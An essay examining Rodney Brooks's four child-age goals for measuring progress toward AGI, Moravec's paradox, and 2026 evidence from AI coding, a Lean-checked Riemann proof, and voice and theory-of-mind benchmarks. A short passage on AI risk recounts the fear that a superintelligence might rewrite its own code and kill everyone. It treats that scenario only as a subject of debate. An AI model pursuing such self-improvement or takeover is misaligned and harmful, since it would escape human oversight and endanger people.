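# Rodney Brooks's Four Child-Age Goals as a Measure of Progress Toward AGI

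## What did Brooks propose, and what was it for?

In July 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed four goals for judging progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with the general ability of a person rather than skill at one kind of task. The goals were the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

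Brooks is an emeritus professor of robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he ran the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007. He also co-founded iRobot, the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He shares the aim of building AGI but is sceptical of AI forecasts. In an essay on seven mistakes people make in predicting the future of AI, Brooks (2017) wrote that AGI is of course possible in principle, and that he would never have started in the field otherwise. He also thought it was much further off than many other commentators did. He meant the four goals to help people who want to build AGI measure their progress.

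### The essay of July 2018

The goals come at the end of a long four-part essay. Brooks posted all four parts on his blog on 15 July 2018, according to Hauert's *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI* (2018), a list of Brooks's writings. The title of the first part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, alludes to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Brooks wanted to give his best guess at everything researchers still had to learn to build AGI.

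Brooks first reviewed the history of AI, which he divided into four main approaches. Symbolic AI, which he dated from 1956, reasons with statements such as "every cat is a mammal". Researchers have taken up and dropped neural networks several times since 1954. Traditional robotics goes back to 1968, and Brooks himself started behaviour-based robotics in 1985. He still suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. He wrote that some things just take a long time. His examples included gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected in 2015.

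In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks described two imaginary machines as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He complained that stupid chatbots had done well at that test. One of his machines is the eldercare worker (ECW), a robot that gives an ageing man, whom Brooks calls Rodney, physical help so that he can stay in his home. Over ten or twenty years, ECW has to learn who belongs to the family and who is only delivering something. It has to tell a used tissue on the floor from a sock, and work out what Rodney means by "the red thing over there" once he has trouble finding nouns. Later it helps him out of bed and in the bathroom. If it notices that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children, it must decide whether to keep quiet.

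The other machine, the services logistics planner (SLP), has no body. A client asks it to plan a whole facility, and Brooks's example is a hospital dialysis ward. SLP must decide on the layout, machines and staffing. Without being told that these things matter, it must also plan for days when bad traffic makes several patients late for treatment they cannot miss, and for relatives who will get bored in the waiting room. It must then explain its choices to an insurance company. Brooks stipulates that this is the first dialysis ward anyone has ever designed, so SLP cannot learn from existing ones. He set no pass mark for either machine. He pointed out that no single multiple-choice test earns a person a PhD, and that people would learn whether an ECW or an SLP was any good only by challenging it over many years.

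*Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* covers seven things that AI could hardly do in 2018, from real perception to bonding with people. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, Brooks turned to what researchers should do about this. He asked for programs with an ongoing existence that could look after their own needs. His example of a program without these qualities was AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He said it had no idea that it was playing a game, and he recalled someone's remark that 200 engineers supported it while a cup of coffee supported Lee. He also wanted researchers to build in some basic modules, for instance for objects, space and causes, because he thought this was quicker than leaving a system to learn everything from data. He proposed the four goals as a way to tell whether this work was making progress. ECW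 and SLP are the machines he wanted the work to lead to, and he expected both to draw on the children's abilities.

### What the children can do

In Brooks's account, a two-year-old sees what things are for. The child can recognise a chair even if it has the wrong number of legs, is made of an unfamiliar material, or is a toy made for a doll. The child can also judge whether a rock would do as a seat, or look for a better spot with something to lean back on. Two-year-olds also have colour constancy, which means they see an object as the same colour when the light on it changes. ECW would need that to find Rodney's red thing.

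Brooks illustrates this goal with a story. A mother was leaving one of his public talks with a noisy small girl when he called her back and asked the child's age. The girl was two, which suited the part of the talk he had just reached. He held up a key from his key ring and asked her what it was. "A key", she said, with a little scorn. She had never seen that key but had presumably seen plenty of others, so this is the easier end of the goal. The harder end is one-shot learning, learning to recognise a kind of thing from a single example. Suppose a child who has never seen a giraffe in any form sees one once, as a drawing, a photograph, a stuffed toy or a live animal for a few seconds. Brooks says the child will from then on recognise a giraffe in any of those forms. He cites no experiment for this and seems to assume his readers have seen it happen.

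Most four-year-olds cannot read or write, and the language goal is almost entirely about talk. They take turns and know when they are interrupting or being interrupted. They use and read tone of voice, gaze and gesture, so a child in a group of three or four can tell that a remark is meant for her without hearing her name. She can follow a conversation for many minutes, make sense of unfinished sentences, and move the conversation along with one or two well-placed words. She copes with background noise and strong, unfamiliar accents, and she notices when someone she knows is speaking oddly. Brooks also lists subtleties of tense, hypotheticals, nonsense talk and lying, including the effort to hide the lie. He gave the machines of 2018 credit for only one item, picking speech out of noise, where he thought recent progress was remarkable. A text-only system could show only part of what he describes.

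By age six, children have what Brooks calls remarkable skill with "their still tiny hands". On seeing an object for the first time, they judge fairly reliably whether lifting it will take one hand, two hands, or both arms with the chest as support. They shape the hand for the grasp as they reach. They tie shoelaces, write legibly, eat floppy food with chopsticks, dress themselves and their dolls, and cut vegetables with a little instruction. They can pick up a cat safely, and most of the time they can wipe their own bottoms. A robot would have to do such things in an unfamiliar place with unfamiliar objects. Brooks wrote in 2018 that no robot could do any of them under those conditions. ECW would need nearly all of these skills, and would have to handle heavier loads because it has to lift and dress an adult.

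At eight, children can state their own beliefs, desires and intentions, at least about concrete things, and they understand that other people's may differ. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend a theory of mind, and one way they test it is the false-belief task. Brooks describes a version with two boxes. A child watches while another person sees that Box A holds a toy elephant and Box B is empty. That person leaves the room, and the experimenter moves the elephant to Box B in full view of the child. The experimenter then asks where the other person will look for it when they return. To pass, the child must predict that the person will look in Box A, where they still believe the elephant is, rather than in Box B, where the child knows it is.

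The task covers only part of what Brooks expects at this age. He also expects the everyday ability to infer what someone wants, and why, from their actions. People use this ability to avoid stating what others can see for themselves and to offer unrequested help, such as pointing and saying "over there" to a stranger who is looking for something.

### Earlier versions of the list

Brooks had been using goals like these for over a decade. Laura Spinney's profile of him in *The Scientist*, *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, dates from about 2005, when he still headed the MIT laboratory. It names two of them as his career goals: the dexterity of a six-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler, who can recognize a cup even when its size or shape changes. Brooks told Spinney that robots had become fairly good at navigation over the previous 20 years, but that none of them manipulated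 its surroundings.

Brooks had set out all four goals by June 2008, when the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum printed his article *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008). *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles* summarizes the article as saying that people are all machines, and in particular robots. It was part of a special report, Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), on the idea that machines cleverer than people will build still cleverer ones in a runaway process. Brooks expected gradual development instead, and he introduced the list as "four basic capabilities that any true AGI would have to possess". He used it again in a lecture in Toulouse, which a flyer from the French public research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, *Robotics* (2008), dates to 5 December of that year. Much of the lecture, to judge by Brooks's slides, *Robotics*, was about markets: military robots, cheaper computing,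 and the ageing populations of Europe, Japan and the United States. He was therefore already thinking about the demand for a robot like ECW ten years before he named it. The slides list the four goals under the heading "But, Also Need Research…".

The ages are the same in all the full versions, and the wording barely changed. The four-year-old has "language capabilities" in both 2008 versions and "language understanding capabilities" in 2018. The extra word does not narrow the goal, since Brooks still expects the child to talk, whisper and sing. The eight-year-old's "social understanding" in Spectrum became "social sophistication" in Toulouse and went back to "understanding" in 2018.

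His time estimates are harder to compare. In 2008 he wrote that a machine with all four capabilities might take 10 years or 100, and he strongly suspected that AGI would not come before 2030. By 2018, ten years had passed and the goals were still unmet, and he was speaking of hundreds of years for human-level AI as a whole.

### Why there is no test

In the 2018 essay, Brooks also explained how he wanted people to judge the goals. His explanation depends on a distinction between performance, which is success on a particular task or test, and competence, which is a general ability that carries over to new situations. He had drawn this distinction in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015), using chess as an example. Programs on a laptop outranked every human player in history, but they could not give a reason why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options, and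 they could teach the game only by playing it.

Brooks illustrated the same point with a photograph in 2017. A person who says that it shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw it and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling systems of the time produced the same caption but could not answer any of these questions.

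People who perform a task well usually have the broader competence that goes with it, but Brooks argued that the same inference fails for machines. A stranger who gives a visitor clear directions probably also knows how to pay on the local bus. Exams rely on this inference, and the people who write them hardly have to think about it, because a student who passes in the ordinary human way has a broader grasp of the subject. Brooks's counterexample was a 1961 program by James Slagle, a doctoral student of Minsky's, which did better than MIT undergraduates on a freshman calculus exam but was no closer to being able to complete a degree.

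Brooks declined to define the goals by tests that children or machines might take. He wanted generally informed people to judge a system after extended interaction with it, and he assumed they would also have spent a lot of time with children of the right age. He compared this to the way people recognise art and pornography without a formal definition. He also avoided tests because he disliked competitions in research, which he thought produce groupthink and a lot of effort spent on gaming the rules. He thought this had happened to the Turing test. Alan Turing used his imitation game in 1950 to discuss objections to the idea of a thinking machine, and the press later turned it into a benchmark. Brooks did not want contests for ECW and SLP either, and was content to let the market choose the best ones.

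This guards against a real danger, but it leaves no way to settle disagreements. Two informed people may spend a month with the same system and reach different conclusions, and a doubter can always ask for another month. Brooks calls the goals "unambiguous levels of competence" and, a few lines later, describes competence as a "much fuzzier notion" than performance. These remarks are consistent only if the level is clear to anyone who knows children while the judging stays informal. His procedure also resembles the test he rejected, because in both, people talk to a machine and form an opinion. But Brooks's judges know what they are dealing with and have time to try it on things its makers did not prepare for. The goals are probably most useful for showing that a system falls short, because people can see without an agreed score that it fails, in unfamiliar conditions, at something any four-year-old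 does daily.

### What he claimed for the four goals

Brooks called the four competences "crucial" for AGI and for anything that people would be willing to call superintelligent. A system would need them to seem natural or as intelligent as a person, and having them would give it "a shot at appearing as intelligent as us". He did not mind whether engineers copied the human way of doing things or found another, just as aeroplanes fly differently from birds. Progress on all four would put researchers part of the way to human-level intelligence for the first time in sixty years, but only "a small part of the way", and less still of the way to superintelligence. The goals are therefore necessary for AGI but far from sufficient.

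The claim of necessity is the more doubtful of the two, because Brooks's own examples count against it. He presents SLP as an instance of AGI and says that all four competences will come into play for ECW and SLP, but SLP has no hands. When he discusses how badly robots handle cloth, meat and human bodies, he remarks that this is all right for SLP but a big problem for ECW. If so, at least one kind of AGI could do without the dexterity of a six-year-old. He may have meant that a planner of hospital wards must understand what hands can do, which is a weaker requirement, but he does not say so explicitly.

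## Why measure a machine against a small child?

Brooks's choice of children follows from an argument that he and other roboticists had been making since the 1980s. It contains four claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others. The first is that the skills evolution refined for longest are the hardest to build. The second is that higher intelligence grew out of those skills, so researchers should expect to need them first. Brooks also holds that a system without them is not generally intelligent, whatever else it can do, and that tests written for people give misleading results when machines take them.

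### Moravec's paradox

Researchers call the claim about difficulty Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual example is chess, where programs could choose a grandmaster's move long before robots could reliably pick up the piece.

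Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He wrote that the large sensory and motor regions of the brain hold a billion years of experience about the world and how to survive in it, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. People see and move so well that they do not notice how difficult these things are. Reasoning seems difficult because they have not yet mastered it.

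Brooks argued along the same lines in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Nearly all of evolution's time therefore went into creatures that could sense their surroundings, move about and stay alive. Brooks concluded that this was the hard part, and that language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly simple once it is in place. His conclusion also implies that the work has to happen in order, starting with sensing, movement and survival.

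Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, criticized the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), where he observed that nobody had tested it. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, score each one for how hard it is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Researchers have instead relied on the tasks that interest them. They pass over thousands that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many that are hard for both, such as identifying hit songs or predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, such as playing soccer (easy for people) and searching the web (easy for AI). Anyone who looks only at these will find that the tasks people find hard are easy for AI and vice versa, even if there is no such pattern across tasks as a whole.

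This is a good objection to the popular version of the paradox, in which anything hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa. It is weaker against Brooks, who only needs the narrower claim that perception, movement and dealing with people are hard to build. Narayanan's other main objection applies directly to that claim. Vision is one of the oldest skills in evolutionary terms, and researchers used to cite it as a standard case of the paradox. Its age did not help predict the sudden jump in object recognition that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) brought around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that jump dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but researchers had lacked the computing power of graphics chips and the idea of using them for AI.

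Brooks had answered a version of this point in 2018. He agreed that deep learning had brought "fantastic advances" in labelling images, but denied that this amounted to seeing. He said one driving system had mistaken a stop sign with a few strips of black and white tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are not. People have perhaps a hundred perceptual tricks, he thought, and learning to label images had given machines few of them. He was probably right about the systems of the time. But after every advance, a defender of the paradox can say that the hard part of perception is whatever machines still get wrong.

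### Theorems and programs before shoelaces

In 2018 Brooks listed writing and debugging computer programs among the things AI could hardly do. He said a system that could read, fix, improve and write code was "not even in the same galaxy".

Brooks ran two small experiments for this part of the essay. In the first, he took a routine of about one line that reverses a linked list, a chain of items each pointing to the next. He replaced every meaningful name in it with a single letter and sent it to two colleagues. One wrote a program to run the routine, crashed it repeatedly, and guessed that it was stepping through a list. The other noticed that values were changing places and worked out on paper that it was reversing the list. In the second experiment, Brooks read a short procedure from a Macintosh text editor. Within a few minutes he had worked out what it was for and that the programmer's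 comment above it was slightly misleading. He guaranteed that no AI program of the day could have done the same, reasoning that if one existed, every programmer would already be using it.

Brooks thought that programmers understand code by using spatial models and "simulating the world" in their heads. A few pages earlier, he had said that people use the same ability to work out why a toilet will not flush. He therefore treated a grasp of the everyday world as a foundation for programming, and a machine without it should be a long way from understanding code. He was also "supremely confident" that it would take more than fifty years for an AI program to fulfill the requirements for an MIT degree.

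Eight years later, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he had moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The roughly 535,000 lines of code took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's AI model Claude. Translation is a favourable case because the old program shows what the new one should do, but it still requires a system to work out what other people's code is for, on a far larger scale than in Brooks's two examples.

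In mathematics the change was greater. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in the subject. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He did not write an ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The next day, the maintainers of Lean's shared mathematics library certified the proof in the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed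 that it proves exactly the statement already in their library, which number theorists had vetted, and had run it through several independent checking programs.

Few people expected this so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. A group of experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium problems, the famous set that includes this one, by the end of the year.

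This order of events fits Moravec's claim about difficulty well. In the middle of the same year, Brooks reviewed his old forecasts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He could find no solid, repeatable demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet. AI had reached the frontier of number theory, but robots still could not do a care assistant's routine work.

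Differences in feedback can also explain this order of events, without appealing to how long ago the skills evolved. Narayanan suggests that AI gets good at a kind of reasoning when its answers can be checked quickly and accurately, as in chess, and that legal reasoning lags because legal arguments can't be checked this way. Lean can check mathematical proofs, and running code partly checks software. But a robot that practises lifting a frail man gets feedback that is slow, expensive and dangerous to obtain. If Moravec was right, physical skills should stay hard for a long time, but if feedback is what matters, they could come quickly once somebody finds a cheap way to practise them.

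Later that year, the same results contradicted some of what Narayanan had written in January, at least for mathematics. He had written that much of his work rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, and that AI reasoning able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields "like law or scientific research" was still very much unsolved. Research mathematics is open-ended in this sense because nobody can list in advance the ideas a proof will need. He had also allowed that he could be wrong about reasoning and that a breakthrough might come "tomorrow". The results don't affect his remarks about law, and his suggestion about checking looks better than before.

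### Did the foundation have to come first?

The order in which Claude gained its abilities weakens the claim about foundations. In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Brooks called the four capabilities fundamental to work on AGI because they "might have been the foundation" from which higher intelligence evolved in human beings. That may well be true of human beings, but it can guide engineers only if machines have to develop in a similar order. Claude did not, since it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without ever having tied a shoelace.

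Alpöge guided Claude closely, so one could object that he supplied the judgement and Claude only the labour. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. The same report contrasts this with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI's model produced most of those from a single prompt, so human guidance cannot explain them.

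A better defence is that language models learn from text by people who have bodies and were once children, and who wrote down much of what they knew about objects, space and one another. Perhaps abstract reasoning does depend on such knowledge, and the models learned enough of it from the text. The claim could then be true in theory, but researchers would still not have to build a child's abilities first. Claude also has some of the abilities on Brooks's list, since language is one of the four goals, and language models are plainly better at that than at anything to do with hands. The evidence against the claim is therefore clearest for manual dexterity.

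Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, defend a weaker version that is harder to refute. They start from what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, actions, number, space and social relations that children have very early, before language could have taught it. Children build on these simple abilities. A young child may think that a row of coins has more in it when someone spreads it out. Once she understands that the number stays the same, she has a basis for arithmetic. Luo and colleagues argue that language models acquired the advanced skills without the simple ones that support them in children. They think this explains why a model could solve hard mathematical problems and still miscount, and why small changes to a question could make it fail.

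On this view, a machine without a child's knowledge may reason very well, but its reasoning will be brittle. The Riemann proof does not settle this. It passed a check that a single invalid step would have failed, but a system can make any number of mistakes on the way to a correct proof if a checker rejects each bad step and lets it try again. Brittleness would show more clearly where nothing catches the errors, for instance in an old man's bathroom. Luo and colleagues do not think the gap is permanent. They see nothing in the basic design of language models that rules out core knowledge, and they propose to teach it with large amounts of synthetic training data.

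Brooks's forecast about the MIT degree runs to 2068, so it has not formally failed. But a model that does research in number theory is unlikely to struggle with undergraduate problem sets. Most of what remains is probably laboratory work and the swimming test, which Brooks mentioned as a joke. If so, the main obstacles are the parts of the degree that need a body, which again supports Brooks's view on difficulty but not his view on foundations.

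### Aeroplanes and birds

Brooks can still say that a machine is not generally intelligent until it has a child's abilities, even if it can prove theorems without them. People often reply that aeroplanes fly without copying birds, so an intelligent machine need not resemble a person.

Brooks accepts part of this, but adds that birds did influence the Wright brothers and that people are still the only working model of intelligence. He also thinks the analogy supports his case more than its users suppose, and writes that "a little more bird would not be all bad". Aeroplanes go faster and further than birds, but personal flight remains unsolved. Nobody can take off from the ground and perch in a tall tree, or land wherever they like without a large and noisy machine.

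This reply answers anyone who thinks that birds' other abilities no longer matter now that aeroplanes exist, but it does not show that those abilities are necessary for flight. An aeroplane that cannot perch still flies. Similarly, a system that could do nearly all intellectual work but could not dress a doll might deserve to be called generally intelligent, and the disagreement would be over the meaning of the term. Brooks also argues that people will not adopt machines they cannot understand or feel empathy for. That is a reason to want social understanding in an eldercare robot, but a machine could be intelligent even if people did not want it in their homes.

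Brooks makes a stronger argument elsewhere in the essay, when he discusses machines that read books. Some people told him that a superintelligence would read books written for superintelligences and could ignore the ones written for people. He answered that if it were so clever, it ought to be able to understand what mere humans understand. Generality is supposed to mean that nothing important is missing, and by that definition a large gap in an ordinary human ability counts against a system, however brilliant it is elsewhere. Brooks added that the first such machines would have to learn from books written for people anyway, which is how language models turned out to learn.

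His critics also use the history of flight to suggest that he is too pessimistic about how long AGI will take. Lord Kelvin and others declared heavier-than-air flight impossible less than a decade before the Wright brothers achieved it. They had seen many failures and had not realised that the missing piece was control. The critics suggest that AGI may also be one insight away. Brooks replied that it lacks at least a hundred such pieces. He may be right about the number, but AI made enormous progress in programming, which was on his own list of hard things, while robot hands lagged far behind. Some pieces can evidently be developed before others are ready, so a long list is a weaker reason to expect a long delay.

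### Tests written for people

The fifty-year forecast about the MIT degree was based on James Slagle's 1961 calculus program, which did symbolic integration on a mainframe with much less computing power than a programmable light switch has now. When Brooks wrote, 57 years later, no program was close to earning a degree. He warned readers to remember this when they heard that an AI had done well on a Japanese college entrance exam or an American eighth-grade science test.

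This still seems right as a warning about exams, but it does not apply to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians want the theorem itself, not evidence of some other ability, and its correctness does not depend on who or what found it. Similarly, a ported program is useful if it runs. Slagle's case becomes relevant again when someone concludes from the theorem that the system must be competent at everything else. Williams raises the possibility that the skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

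Exams may be unreliable, but Brooks's informal judging has the opposite weakness, because a sceptic can always declare the goals unmet. His scoring of his own predictions shows how this might happen. Around the start of 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases in which something looks just like what he said would take much longer, but "the underlying achievement is not what everyone expected". He still wants to claim that his prediction was accurate in such cases.

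Brooks gives two examples. Waymo's taxis appear to drive themselves, but remote workers can send them commands, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Customer agents take calls from passengers, and gig workers come out to shut doors that people have left open. The "flying cars" now under development are electric helicopters without wheels, whereas he had meant vehicles that could both drive on a road and fly. Both distinctions are reasonable, but Brooks makes the forecast, decides what everyone had expected, and then judges the result himself. He does relax his terms in one place, by counting taxis with remote helpers when he judges his prediction that no driverless taxi service would reach 50 large American cities before 2028. But he was sure that the prediction would hold even so.

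Brooks's best defence is that he said in advance what would count as success. His 2018 essay describes dozens of things that children do, and it requires a robot to do the physical ones in a new environment with objects it has never seen. Anybody can check whether a robot opens the blinds in an unfamiliar house, and whether someone is steering it from another room. Brooks refused to set an exam, but others can still hold him to these descriptions. This would be harder for social understanding, because he describes those abilities more loosely, and a determined sceptic could keep denying for a long time that a machine had them.

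### The argument in debates about AI risk

Brooks wrote his pages on programming to answer the fear that a superintelligence will rewrite its own code, grow exponentially cleverer and kill everyone. He argued that it would first have to understand the code that people had cobbled together, and that no AI could follow even one small procedure from a text editor. This was a strong reply in 2018, but it no longer works because AI can now follow such code. That does not prove the fear correct, since translating a program is different from discovering how to make an AI more intelligent. Williams leaves open whether current models can speed up AI progress.

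The Riemann proof caused alarm. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether it was the beginning of superintelligence. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for many years, as calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

Narayanan thinks that arguments like Moravec's mislead people in both directions. People who believe that reasoning is a separate skill and easy for computers expect machines to outdo humans at science, business and government, and warn of mass unemployment in office jobs. They also assume that robots will improve so slowly that nobody needs to prepare for their effects on jobs and safety. He calls this false comfort, because a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as the one in vision.

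Brooks avoids the first of these errors only because he adds the claim about foundations. If reasoning is easy to build, there is cause for alarm about reasoning machines, but the alarm is premature if machines must first have the abilities of a small child. The events of 2026 removed much of the support for the claim that those abilities must come first, but not for the claim that reasoning is easy to build, so the argument Brooks used to calm people is now less reassuring.

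Narayanan would prefer that people prepare for technologies already in sight instead of relying on such forecasts. He thinks there is usually time, because even breakthroughs spread slowly. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. These examples seem a fair comparison for care robots, which companies would have to manufacture, sell and repair. They are less reassuring about software, because programmers can start using a new model on the computers they already own.

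## Do language models understand language and people as children do?

Two of the four goals, the language understanding of a four-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, can be met without hands. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, should do best on these two.

LLMs now clearly meet a good part of the language goal. They follow complicated sentences, subtleties of tense, hypotheticals and deliberate nonsense, and they can keep track of a much longer conversation than the "many minutes" Brooks expected of a child. Brooks wrote as early as January 2023, in a comment he reprinted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), that ChatGPT and similar systems were inconsistent but had gone far beyond the old comparisons with the Turing test.

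However, Brooks was mostly describing live talk, which an LLM that only reads and writes text avoids.

### Taking turns

Full-Duplex-Bench is a common test of full-duplex voice systems, which can listen while they speak. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), the first version has 353 samples in which the user only pauses, 119 in which the user finishes, 200 in which the user interrupts and 55 for backchannels, the "mm-hm" sounds that listeners make. The main score is how often the system takes the turn, which it should do when the user has finished but not when the user is only pausing.

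*D2* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-Omni-D2, an ordinary voice model that its developers converted to full-duplex. It started talking after 99.2% of finished turns, with an average delay of about half a second, and responded to 99.5% of interruptions. But it kept quiet in only 21.3% of short pauses and cut in during the rest. BayLing-Duplex, another system in the comparison, kept quiet in 72.2% of pauses but took more than five seconds to reply once the user had finished. It is easy to achieve either speed or politeness at the expense of the other. Four-year-olds also interrupt, but Brooks says they know when they are doing it.

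Specialised detectors do better. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems, and the strongest detected 84.5% of turn endings and 94.5% of interruptions, with median delays of about 0.4 seconds and 1 second respectively. That system only predicts who is about to speak, so a conversational agent would still have to understand what people said and think of a reply.

### Knowing who is being addressed

Brooks expected a child in a group of three or four to know that a remark is meant for her without hearing her name. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this with 2,000 scenarios in which three or four people talk in the presence of an assistant called Aria. Each scenario contains one request that Aria has to answer, as well as turns when Aria should stay silent, for instance because someone is thinking aloud or talking to another person. In one version of each scenario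 the speaker names Aria, and in the other only the context shows whom the request is for. The systems heard continuous audio with no transcript.

MiniCPM-o 4.5 did best on most measures among the eight systems, all of which have openly available weights. It began a new reply within five seconds to 94.8% of requests that named Aria and 94.0% of those that did not, and it spoke out of turn after only 4% of requests meant for other people or devices. It therefore seems to have inferred from context whom a speaker was addressing. However, fewer than half of its answers were correct. When another person settled the question while it was still answering, it stopped in time in only about 56% of cases. Most of the other systems did far worse. PersonaPlex talked almost continuously and kept quiet in only 840 of the 20,360 places where it should have. FLM-Audio gave two correct answers out of 1,901.

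Ma and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial model from Google, written transcripts that identified the speakers. It responded to 94.7% of the requests that named Aria but only 30.4% of those that did not, even though these also needed an answer. Its instructions also told it when to stay silent, which may have made it cautious.

An AI model wrote the scripts for these conversations, and the voices were computer-generated. *BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, 2026) used 9,498 real utterances from recorded meetings and from conversations filmed through smart glasses. It tested whether a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, could tell who was speaking and to whom. Marking on the image where the voice came from raised the model's accuracy on the speaker from 54% to 74%. Its accuracy on the person addressed rose by only about two points and stayed between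 roughly 50% and 62%, depending on the recordings. The model did about as well with the transcript alone as with any images.

Lobandi and colleagues conclude that the hard part is telling whether a remark is for one person or the whole group, and that this depends more on the words than on where people are. That may be right, but they also cite earlier research in which gaze and head direction were fairly strong clues to whom someone was addressing. A model that gains almost nothing from seeing people's faces may be bad at reading them, which Brooks said four-year-olds do.

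None of these studies compares the machine's score with a four-year-old's. They also focus on timing and addressing, and don't measure whether a system can cope with an unfamiliar strong accent or notice that a familiar person is speaking oddly. Commercial voice products may be better than the open systems Ma and colleagues tested. Still, the language goal looks only partly met, because the voice systems in these tests were often clumsy in situations that four-year-olds deal with every day, even though LLMs handle harder sentences than any four-year-old can.

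### Does the amount of text matter?

People often object that LLMs need vastly more language than a child does. The BabyLM research competition asks what models can learn from an amount that is plausible for a growing child. In *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025) trained small models on the competition's limit of 100 million words, with ten passes through the text. They then tested how often the models assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one paired with it. Guessing would give 50%. Their best text-only model scored 74.8%, and their best model that also learned from pictures scored 73.8%. The models were tiny by current standards, so these scores do not establish an upper limit on what models can learn from 100 million words.

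The amount of data a system needs matters a lot for theories of how children learn, but hardly at all for the language goal as Brooks worded it, since he did not mind whether engineers copied the way humans learn. He asked for efficient learning in the two-year-old's goal, where a system must learn to recognize giraffes from one example, but not in the language goal. The amount of data would matter indirectly if a system could not learn a family's names and private words after hearing them a few times, because ECW would need to do that.

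### A bag of popcorn

Most of the evidence on the eight-year-old's social understanding comes from false-belief tasks like the one with the toy elephant. In another, an LLM reads a short text about a woman who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. The LLM has to say what she believes is in the bag, and the correct answer is chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn, so she has no false belief.

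*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the long argument that this small change started. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 passed the original task but often failed when he altered it in such ways. The model seemed to rely on the story's familiar structure. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. Both results are now out of date because the models are much better.

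De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated the argument with newer models, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. Most of these were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model got full marks only if its explanation was also correct. The models were nearly perfect on the classic stories, even when asked what one character believed about another's belief. They also did very well on stories about lies, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, and GPT-5 made no mistakes on these.

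The classic task is so famous that models sometimes identified it in their reasoning, so De Haan and colleagues wrote new variations based on Ullman's principles. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. It corrected its answer when they asked why. With reasoning switched on, Claude got full marks on five of the seven kinds of variation.

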